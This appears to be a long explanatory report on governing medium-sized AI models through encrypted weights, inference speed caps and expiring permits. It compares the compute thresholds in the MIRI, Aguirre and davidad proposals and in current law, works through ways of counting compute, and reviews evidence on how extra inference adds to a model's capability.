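# Governing medium-sized AI models by controlling how they are run: encrypted weights, inference speed limits and metered permits

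## Medium-sized training runs and the case for controlling how models are run

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it needs. Most of its rules apply when a developer trains a model. If the training exceeds a certain amount of computation, the developer must report it, accept inspectors, or not train the model at all. A smaller group of proposals applies when somebody runs the model. These proposals matter most for medium-sized models, whose training uses enough computation to concern a regulator but not enough to justify a ban. A developer could train such a model, but it would run only on approved chips, at a limited speed, and for as long as a regulator kept renewing its permission.

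### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the network text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run or alter the model, and can copy the weights like any other computer file.

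Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. When a user sends a question, the model computes a reply one token (a unit of text, often part of a word) at a time. A single request takes far less computation than training did. But for a system with hundreds of millions of users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

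The usual measure of computation is the floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs up to about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these sixteen chips would need 7.3 days for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and two years for one of 10^24, assuming a faster 8-bit number format and half of peak speed. On the same assumptions, a developer would need about 1,300 H100s to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months, and about 130,000 to finish one of 10^27 in the same time.

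Regulators like FLOP because developers can estimate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and models trained with more computation tend to perform better. Training computation is much less closely related to danger than to performance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, not as a measure of how harmful they are.

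### The middle band and the three controls

A medium-sized training run is large enough for a scheme to impose duties on it, but too small for the scheme to forbid it or require supervision during training. The thresholds differ between proposals, sometimes by a factor of a thousand.

Three controls could apply to a model produced by such a run. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. A cap would limit how much inference a system could do per unit of time. The operator would also need permits, which are digitally signed, expiring permissions that a chip checks before it does a stated amount of computation. These controls depend on each other. Without encryption, an operator could move the weights to a chip that doesn't check for permits or enforce the cap. If there were no permits, an encrypted model would keep running wherever it had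 started, regardless of what people later learned about it. And an operator with permits but no cap could use a month's permitted computation in an afternoon.

The three controls come from separate authors. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) contains an early version of the permit. They sketched AI chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic permissions, a "crypto drip", to keep working. A regulatory agency would issue the permissions to a project that had passed a safety review, and the project would distribute them across its hardware. If the permissions expired quickly, the agency could shut down the whole project by sending no more. They credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, who described it in 2022. They also imagined software with a built-in expiry date. They did not propose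 encrypting weights for this purpose or define a middle band.

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes putting a tamper-resistant secure processor next to every high-performance AI chip to check each job against whatever rules governments have agreed on. The possible rules include requiring a non-expired licence for computations "of a certain size range" and encrypting weights so that they work only on specified chips of the same kind. The size range is the closest the memo comes to a middle band. Neither the memo's list of rules nor the policy options in the project's *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) include a limit on inference speed.

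Aguirre's later list, in the *How to not build AGI* chapter of his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, includes metered licences and a speed limit among the functions that chip security could make possible, but leaves out encrypted weights. Other papers from 2025 each cover one control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers the encryption of weights while a chip is using them, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* covers signed licences that a chip can tell from forgeries, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* covers a fixed budget of FLOP for each chip, which a central authority would renew. Combining all three controls for medium-sized runs is therefore a synthesis that no single author has defended as a whole, and the evidence for one control does not carry over to the others.

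Cloud companies already exercise a weaker form of control by deciding which customers may send requests to a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found such access controls in commercial use at four vendors. Google's Vertex AI platform, for instance, requires customers to complete an explicit consent step before using certain advanced models. These controls apply only to a platform's customers, so they don't restrict someone who has the weights and owns the chips to run them.

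### Arguments for and against waiting until a model runs

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The argument for controlling inference starts from this problem, because a rule that applies only to training has to decide whether to allow a model before its abilities are known. Those abilities can also improve after training. Developers fine-tune models on special tasks or teach them to use tools, which can make them more capable with a small fraction of the original computation, and extra computation at inference can partly substitute for extra training. A regulator that controlled inference could test the finished model, allow it to run, and revise that decision later.

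Control over how a model is run is hard to regain once its weights are out. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, the weights leaked within a week and spread over a file-sharing network. Other developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are called open weights. The MIRI draft treats stopping people from using already published weights as infeasible, and aims only to stop large modifications to them. A duty to encrypt would have to apply from the end of training, before the first readable copy leaves the developer.

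A country that bans medium-sized training runs also loses whatever benefits those models would have brought. MIRI's proposal lists this loss among its drawbacks. Controls on inference would keep some of the benefits but require a much more elaborate system.

The same authors make the main case against controlling how models are run. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments have to control both training and inference. Controls on inference, they write, "would require more invasive measures". Under their proposal, training runs happen in declared buildings that inspectors can visit, whereas inference happens all the time, wherever there are chips and customers.

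Aguirre, who proposes controls on inference, argues in Keep the Future Human that a system built at great expense creates enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. He calls it dangerous to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe. This counts against any scheme that permits training and relies on restraint later, though less strongly for medium-sized models than for the largest ones, because less money is at stake.

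Inference speed limits and metered permits directly limit harms that depend on quantity, such as thousands of copies of a model writing fraudulent messages, probing computer networks or speeding up AI research day and night. If one good answer is enough to do harm, such as a workable recipe for a pathogen, it makes little difference whether the answer takes a second or an hour. The controls then help only if the issuer refuses permits altogether and the encryption holds. The middle band therefore makes most sense if it contains models that would do harm through quantity and few that could do it with a single answer. Regulators cannot tell whether this is so from training FLOP alone.

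### Where three proposals draw their lines

The MIRI draft sets the lowest compute thresholds. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance to an international technical body and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body may monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. Training above 10^24, the Strict Threshold, is illegal unless the body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

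A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training, and to any new training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the limit is meant to stop people from developing them much further.

Under the MIRI draft, hardly any runs count as medium-sized by the definition above, because duties, approval and possible monitoring all begin at 10^22. The draft does have a middle band, but there authorities control only the training, not how the finished model is run.

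Aguirre's thresholds are far higher. Keep the Future Human proposes that developers report the computation used to train and operate every model above 10^25 FLOP, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. It also proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference. Between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, a developer's obligations would depend on the nature of the system as well as its size. The *Appendixes* sort systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. For a system strong in two of the three, the developer would only have to register before training, but would need an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays under a set level) and independent audits before deployment. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security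 plan before training starts.

That treatment of two-out-of-three systems is close to the idea of the middle band, with light rules on training and heavy duties on use. Aguirre adds a financial incentive. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm without proof of fault, unless they stayed under a size limit set at a tenth of the caps or lower, which for training means 10^26 FLOP at most.

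The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, defines his two thresholds by what they trigger, without giving FLOP figures. Beyond the Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors must oversee the run as it happens. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's computing budget, and can pause the run at any time, subject to appeal. Beyond the Horizon threshold, a run is forbidden by default. An exception requires a supermajority of an international board of experts and the unanimous consent of the parties' representatives.

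Medium-sized runs in his scheme are those below the Frontier threshold. He warns against reading the proposal as a dismissal of their potential for misuse, but suggests that evaluators can safely wait until such a run is over to evaluate the model, as long as nobody has yet exposed people or vulnerable computer systems to its outputs. This is a rudimentary control on how the model is run, since it allows developers to train the model but not yet to let it act on anything. He leaves licensing and registration to later work.

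Aguirre's reporting threshold is ten times higher than the point at which MIRI would ban training, so their middle bands do not touch. The MIRI draft would have outlawed the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, while Aguirre would not have required anyone to report it. The thresholds differ because the two proposals aim to prevent different things. MIRI expects better algorithms to make a given amount of computation more productive, so it left a margin by setting its limit below the level it considers dangerous today. Aguirre's cap is meant to stop superintelligence, and he admits that a limit on computation, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop systems that could cause serious social disruption.

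All three proposals allow the thresholds to change. davidad would raise both thresholds slightly every day, so that capabilities don't jump suddenly after a pause ends. A fast expert vote would lower them when a discovery makes training more efficient. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the member states on its council approve it. Aguirre would let an international agency raise or lower the cap.

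### Training thresholds in law

Legislators have used thresholds more cautiously, as triggers for paperwork and testing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first, requiring reporting above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models above it have stricter duties, including evaluating the model and tracking serious incidents. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which also defined the models it covered by their training computation. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

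These laws and orders apply above a minimum training size, but none sets a maximum. Their training thresholds do not limit inference either. The European count comes closest to mentioning it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the Act adds up the computation spent on improving a model "prior to deployment", including the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Inference therefore counts toward the total when it generates training data, but not when it serves users, however many questions the model answers.

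### How to count the computation behind a model

FLOP totals reported for the same model can differ a hundredfold because there is no agreed standard for which operations to count. The usual estimate covers only the final pre-training run, the long initial stage of training on general data, and leaves out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The European rule includes more. The vetoed Californian bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3×10^25 operations, and as a derivative of the original if it used fewer.

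Aguirre defines the compute causal graph of a model's output, such as a paragraph of text, as the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. The set includes the inference that produced the text, the training that produced the weights, and the preparation of the training data. If some of that data came from another model, that model's computations belong to the set too, and so on backwards. The tracing stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, the accountant assumes a dependence unless there is a clear reason to rule one out.

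Keep the Future Human derives three quantities from the graph. Training Compute is all the computation that went into the finished network. Output Compute is all the computation that went into one output, so it also includes inference. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous one. For a model that runs steadily, this is roughly the speed in FLOP/s of the cluster it runs on. The 10^27 cap applies to Output Compute, so a model trained close to the limit would have little room left for very long computations at inference.

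Developers could game one of Aguirre's rules. If a developer trains several models and discards most of them based on human judgement, the discarded models do not count, on the reasoning that the person, rather than the discarded computation, shaped what remained. A developer could therefore train fifty models, have an engineer pick the best, and report only the computation used to train that one. If a program had made the same choice automatically, all fifty would seem to count.

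davidad's count is also recursive. It takes in every computation in the causal history of a run, including any base model that the developer fine-tunes and any model that may have generated part of the training data. Where Aguirre stops at a human intervention, davidad stops at a date. Data that provably existed before September 2021 needs no further tracing, and a run that starts from random numbers and uses only such data gets a safe harbour. A date is easier to check than the significance of a human edit. It also grows less convenient every year, because more and more of the available text is newer than that and may owe something to a model.

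He then weights each operation by its number format. Computers can store a number in 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and fewer bits mean faster but coarser arithmetic. His provisional coefficients convert each multiplication into "standard FLOPs":

| Number format | Standard FLOPs per multiplication |
|---|---|
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.7 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1.0 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1.2 |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 1.3 |
| 64-bit (FP64) | 1.33 |

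The values rise slowly because extra precision adds little to what a model learns. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would lower the count by about 42 per cent, although each number would take up 75 per cent fewer bits. davidad regards the values as negotiable and wants to base them on training runs that are identical except for the format. Under the cruder rule in the MIRI draft, the developer works out both the 16-bit equivalent and the plain number of operations and uses the higher figure, so moving to a smaller format does not lower the count.

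Nobody can yet reliably verify any of this if a developer lies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, describes systems that would track the FLOP a developer has used and prevent double counting, but classes them as still requiring research and development. The recursive methods would need a more capable system than counting a single run does, because they require records from every earlier model in the chain, and some of those models may belong to other companies.

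### A worked example: a distilled model

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a common way to make a small model that performs better than its size would suggest. The totals from different methods of counting training compute vary most for models made this way.

Take a teacher that required 10^26 FLOP to train and a student whose own training run requires 10^24. The teacher also has to write the student's training data. By a common approximation, training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for every text token, and running it takes two. If the teacher has ten times as many weights as the student and writes each text token that the student trains on once, the writing costs 10 × (2/6) × 10^24, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. So there are three amounts to include or leave out:

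- the student's training, 0.01×10^26
- the writing of the data, 0.033×10^26
- the teacher's training, 1×10^26

| Method of counting | What enters the sum | Total | Where the student falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Student's training | 10^24 FLOP | Upper edge of the band that needs approval |
| EU AI Act, on its wording | Student's training and the writing of the data | 4.3×10^24 FLOP | Below the 10^25 line |
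| Keep the Future Human | All three amounts | 1.04×10^26 FLOP | Between reporting (10^25) and the cap (10^27) |
| davidad, all in 16-bit format | All three amounts, times 1.2 | 1.25×10^26 standard FLOPs | At least as high as the teacher |

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and the definition does not mention a teacher model. The student's training run is exactly at the Strict Threshold. It is still legal with approval, because the draft bans only runs that exceed the threshold. Inspectors also see the training data and code before the run starts, and they could refuse approval if distillation is missing from the list of permitted techniques. The teacher, at a hundred times the legal maximum, could exist only if somebody had trained it before the agreement or under an exemption. If the developer had started from the teacher's weights instead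 of a fresh network, the run would count as post-training and use ten times the 10^23 limit.

The student's compute total under the EU AI Act depends on the size of the teacher model. The Act's wording includes generating synthetic data but does not mention training the model that generates it. The student stays under 10^25 FLOP if the teacher is ten times its size, but if the teacher is more than 27 times its size, generating the data would by itself exceed that threshold.

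Under Aguirre's method, the teacher's training makes up about 96 per cent of the student's total. Counting it moves the student from a size that nobody has to report into the middle of the band, and just past the 10^26 FLOP at which protection from strict liability would end at the latest. davidad's thresholds have no numbers, so the student's band is unknown. But the student's total includes the teacher's, so a student can never fall into a lighter band than its teacher unless the thresholds change.

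Counting the teacher's compute makes sense when the student inherits capability from the larger run. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP can be more capable if it learned from a strong teacher than if it learned from ordinary text, and a count of its own run would miss this. But the recursive methods do not measure how much the student inherited. A tiny program that sorts customer complaints, trained on a few thousand labels written by the teacher, would also be counted at more than 10^26 FLOP and need reporting. Under Aguirre's stopping rule, the teacher's compute would not count if a person substantially corrected the labels. But a developer could also use this rule to avoid reporting a capable student, by paying people to edit the teacher's outputs just enough to call the change significant.

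Under controls on inference, the choice of method determines whether the student's developer has to encrypt the weights, and the developer needs to know this before the training run ends. But a developer who distils from a competitor's model through a paid service may not know how many FLOP the teacher's training took.

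## What additional inference does for a model's capabilities

Using more computation to run a finished model can let the same weights solve harder problems, and a count of training computation leaves this out. An operator can let the model work longer on one problem, have it make many attempts and pick one, or run many copies on separate jobs. A developer can also use inference during training, by having a model write material that it or a later model learns from. An inference cap would not restrict all these uses equally, so the case for a cap depends on how much each use adds.

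### Longer work on a single problem

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models that work as agents also run programs, read the results and try again. All of this uses tokens, and evaluators usually stop a model after a fixed number of them. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, raised that limit to between ten and a thousand times its usual level in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

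The main experiment in AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times and could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, including both the tokens it read and those it wrote. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent on two sets of software tasks and by about 22 per cent on mathematics and academic questions, although one of the tests in the second group stopped at 5 million tokens.

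AISI measures a model's ability in computer security by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this kind of attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance had not levelled off at the larger budget.

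The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These estimates come only from security and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before.

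### Many attempts and a selection step

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of producing a right answer in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to produce one in 1,000. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the problem.

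The operator still has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but most work has no such checker. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) therefore distinguishes coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, from the accuracy of the single answer a system returns. Without a sound checker, a system might return its most common answer. It then fails on every problem where that answer is wrong, so its accuracy levels off with more attempts even though coverage keeps rising.

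Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, chart two cases in which more attempts helped. On a coding benchmark, a thousand times more inference helped more than a hundred times more training. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training.

In the AISI experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The system marked each answer right or wrong in half of the runs, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other half. Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark. Feedback on correctness made the most difference on expert-knowledge questions and on one of the two sets of software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on medical and expert-knowledge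 questions and worst on tasks where the model works step by step in a computer environment that keeps its changes.

A developer who expects to use many attempts at each problem should train a different model from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million weights. In one comparison they allowed each model 2×10^9 FLOP per token, shared among all its attempts, which is enough for 200 attempts by the smallest model but only one by the largest. The best use of a given amount of training compute was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the customary 20 tokens per weight. They confirmed this by training such models, though only on simple tasks and below a billion weights. Their score also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes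 a perfect method for picking out the right attempt. Selection also matters in the mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where extra inference beats extra training if the system that scores the attempts is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

### Many copies at once

Running more copies of a model on separate jobs gets more work done but does not enable the model to do harder work, so it does not raise benchmark scores. *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, by the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that doubling inference doubles both the number of copies running and the total output. The institute's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that operators were also getting more agent work out of each unit of computing.

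An operator with a fixed number of chips must trade off running more copies of a model against letting each copy reason for longer. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times more inference to reach the same ability, the chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. An inference cap would make this trade-off permanent, because an operator at the limit could run either a few strong agents or many weaker ones.

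### Inference inside training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 6×10^23 FLOP and required the model to generate about 2 trillion tokens. That is about 20 per cent of the compute used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

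If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, a quarter of this computation is inference, since training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it. The whole stage used six times the computation that the MIRI draft would allow for post-training.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much additional pre-training would have matched the improvement from reasoning. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on two mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times more training compute. The estimate combines the effects of reinforcement learning and the longer answers it produces, so it cannot show how much of the gain a cap on deployment would remove.

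### How much inference replaces a tenfold cut in training

Most published exchange rates between training and inference compute go back to *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). The paper examines five techniques, including repeated attempts at coding problems and game-playing programs that search through future moves. Each technique can replace training compute only over a limited range, which ends where cutting training compute by another factor of ten would require increasing inference compute more than a millionfold. The paper also finds that a single inference usually takes close to the square root of the compute used for training.

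In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the trade on newer models during a fellowship at MIRI. He matched public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute, grouped the models into bands and averaged the ten best results in each band.

| Source | Tasks | Increase in inference | Training compute replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
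| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Coding and formal proofs, with cheap checking of answers | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord | Not tied to one kind of task | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
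| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond, at a score of 70 per cent | 14 times as many tokens | 10 times |

To make up for a tenfold cut in training, an operator needs between 10 and 100 times more inference on most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla gives his exchange rate between training and inference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25. But the two token counts behind it, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14.

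His ratio is in tokens, and a smaller model uses less computation per token. By the square-root rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would use about a third as much per token. The increase in computation would then be roughly five to eight times, depending on which of his two figures is right. A cap measured in FLOP/s would therefore restrict the substitution less than the token counts suggest. The comparison also mixes models released at different times, so better training methods may explain part of the difference.

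He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, so release date could not explain the difference between them. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every inference budget.

### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, which a developer uses to make a better model. His main argument against relying on training thresholds is that, if more inference at deployment raises capability, a model trained below a threshold can perform like one trained above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. He expects operators to do this first for a few important tasks, where they can afford a very large increase.

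*Beyond Training* goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability empirically false for leading models. The measurements support a weaker claim. Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra inference could save as much training compute as in Ord's example only on tasks whose answers are easy to check. On most other tasks, the substitution stops being worthwhile once it has cut training compute by a factor of 10 to 100, which would raise the 10^24 model to the level of a 10^25 or 10^26 model. That is below 10^27 but at or above the European threshold.

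Ord accepts that performance often reaches a plateau, and he does not want to abandon training thresholds. The most capable systems will probably still combine large training runs with a lot of inference. He suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained for heavy inference, though he admits that this would complicate the rules and blur the line between covered and uncovered models. He also suggests testing a model's abilities directly, with a large inference budget.

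Heavy use of inference at deployment would also change the value of encrypting weights. Ord reasons that if inference is the main cost of using a model, stealing the weights saves a thief little. But someone who wants only a few good answers, for example about how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, does not need to run the model at scale, and with more inference, more models become good enough for that purpose. Encryption would then matter less for preventing commercial theft, but more models would be worth protecting from this kind of misuse. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many smaller sites, so Ord expects data-centre monitoring, checks on cloud customers and chip export controls to become less effective.

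A developer could use inference during training by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017, playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days. The finished network reached 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it searched through future moves, while the best humans are in the low 3,000s. It still reached 3,055 without the search, because training had put part of the benefit of earlier searches into the weights.

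It is unclear whether this works for language models. Ord notes that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it by October 2025. Ruiloba Portilla found that conditions for it were improving, as the cost of running one standard collection of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheaper inference makes it cheaper to generate training data, but his data cannot show whether developers are repeating the cycle. A cap that covered only services to customers would not affect any of this, so it would have to cover the developer's own chips as well, and an overseer would need a way to tell reinforcement learning from ordinary inference.

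### Four routes around a training threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to make a more capable system without crossing a threshold on training compute:

- Fine-tuning an existing model. This begins to raise general performance measurably, by about 2 per cent, when it uses around 14 per cent as much computation as the original training. They want regulators to count it above 15 per cent.
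- Reusing a model, through distillation or a related method. The saving can reach about ten times.
- Expanding a model by adding untrained weights to a trained network and then training the larger one. This saves 20 to 76 per cent.
- Using more inference than is usual for a model of that size. An increase of 100 to 1,000 times usually replaces about 100 times as much training.

A regulator could close the first three routes by counting training more carefully, but an operator can take the fourth after training has ended, without changing the weights.

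Pistillo and Villalobos propose to convert the excess inference into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model is trained with 10^24 FLOP and a normal inference takes about 10^11, but the developer spends 10^15 instead. They treat this as equivalent to 100 times more training compute, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, though going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four. Whichever they meant, the same weights would be below the European threshold with normal inference and above it with the larger amount. A training regulator sees only the weights, so somebody would have to check how each operator runs them.

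They doubt that many developers will use this route, since it makes every request more expensive. That argument is good for services with millions of users, but much weaker for someone who wants to solve a few hard problems and can pay $60 for each attempt.

### Where returns flatten and what a medium-sized model gains

On HealthBench, which grades replies to medical questions against doctors' criteria, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual inference budget. AISI reports that extra inference helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus on science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests for every half-year of model releases he examined. His data cover only single runs, so they don't show what repeated attempts with a checker would add.

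*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if inference multiplies the effect of training in the way Villalobos and Atkinson suggest, exponential growth in inference will bring the same diminishing returns as growth in training. AISI's security tests are the main exception so far, and AISI expects performance to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

Older models gained much less. According to AISI, until November 2025 many models levelled off early on security tasks because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes or could not plan far ahead. Newer ones benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. The larger of the two gpt-oss models also gained more than the smaller one, but only on some tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional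 tokens, while on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

How much an inference cap would limit a medium-sized model depends on whose thresholds define "medium-sized". The smaller gpt-oss model took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP to train, which is within the MIRI draft's band of 10^22 to 10^24. If it is typical, capping inference for models of that size would prevent little on the hardest tasks, because they could not use the extra inference well anyway. The case for a cap is stronger in Aguirre's band of 10^25 to 10^27, which covers much larger models. However, AISI compared models by age rather than size. If recent models can use large token budgets because of better training methods, a small model trained with those methods may be able to as well. Ruiloba Portilla found that the token budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a permit issuer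 would need to keep updating the cap.

A speed limit also does not remove an ability that depends on the total number of tokens. The 30 million tokens needed for The Last Ones take a little over 8 hours at 1,000 tokens per second and 35 days at 10 tokens per second, ignoring the time that other programs need. A system limited to 1,000 tokens per second could complete fewer than three such attacks a day, which matters if the danger depends on how many there are. But 10,000 ordinary requests of 3,000 tokens each also use 30 million tokens, so any service with a moderate number of customers has room for one long attack. To prevent even one, the issuer would have to limit the tokens spent on each task. An operator could get around that by splitting the task into short requests, each starting from a summary of the last.

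## The chip features these controls need

Token limits, expiring permits and rules about where weights may run must hold even if the machine's owner tries to bypass them. An ordinary computer runs whatever its owner loads onto it. A chip in one of these schemes must start with known software, prove to outsiders what that software is, and block some of the jobs its owner submits.

Much of the published engineering work comes from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) project, whose 2024 memo proposed a secure processor beside every AI chip. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned two longer reports, which came out in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its uses, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers how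 to build it.

### Secure boot, stored keys and attestation

Firmware is the low-level program that operates a device's components. A chip with secure boot checks the digital signature on its firmware each time it starts, and loads only firmware the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a secret private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Rollback protection stores the lowest acceptable version number in secure memory, so the owner cannot reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw.

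The chip also needs its own private key to sign statements. Nvidia fuses such keys into the H100 during manufacture. An alternative is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives the key from tiny physical differences between devices, so there is no stored copy for a scanner to find.

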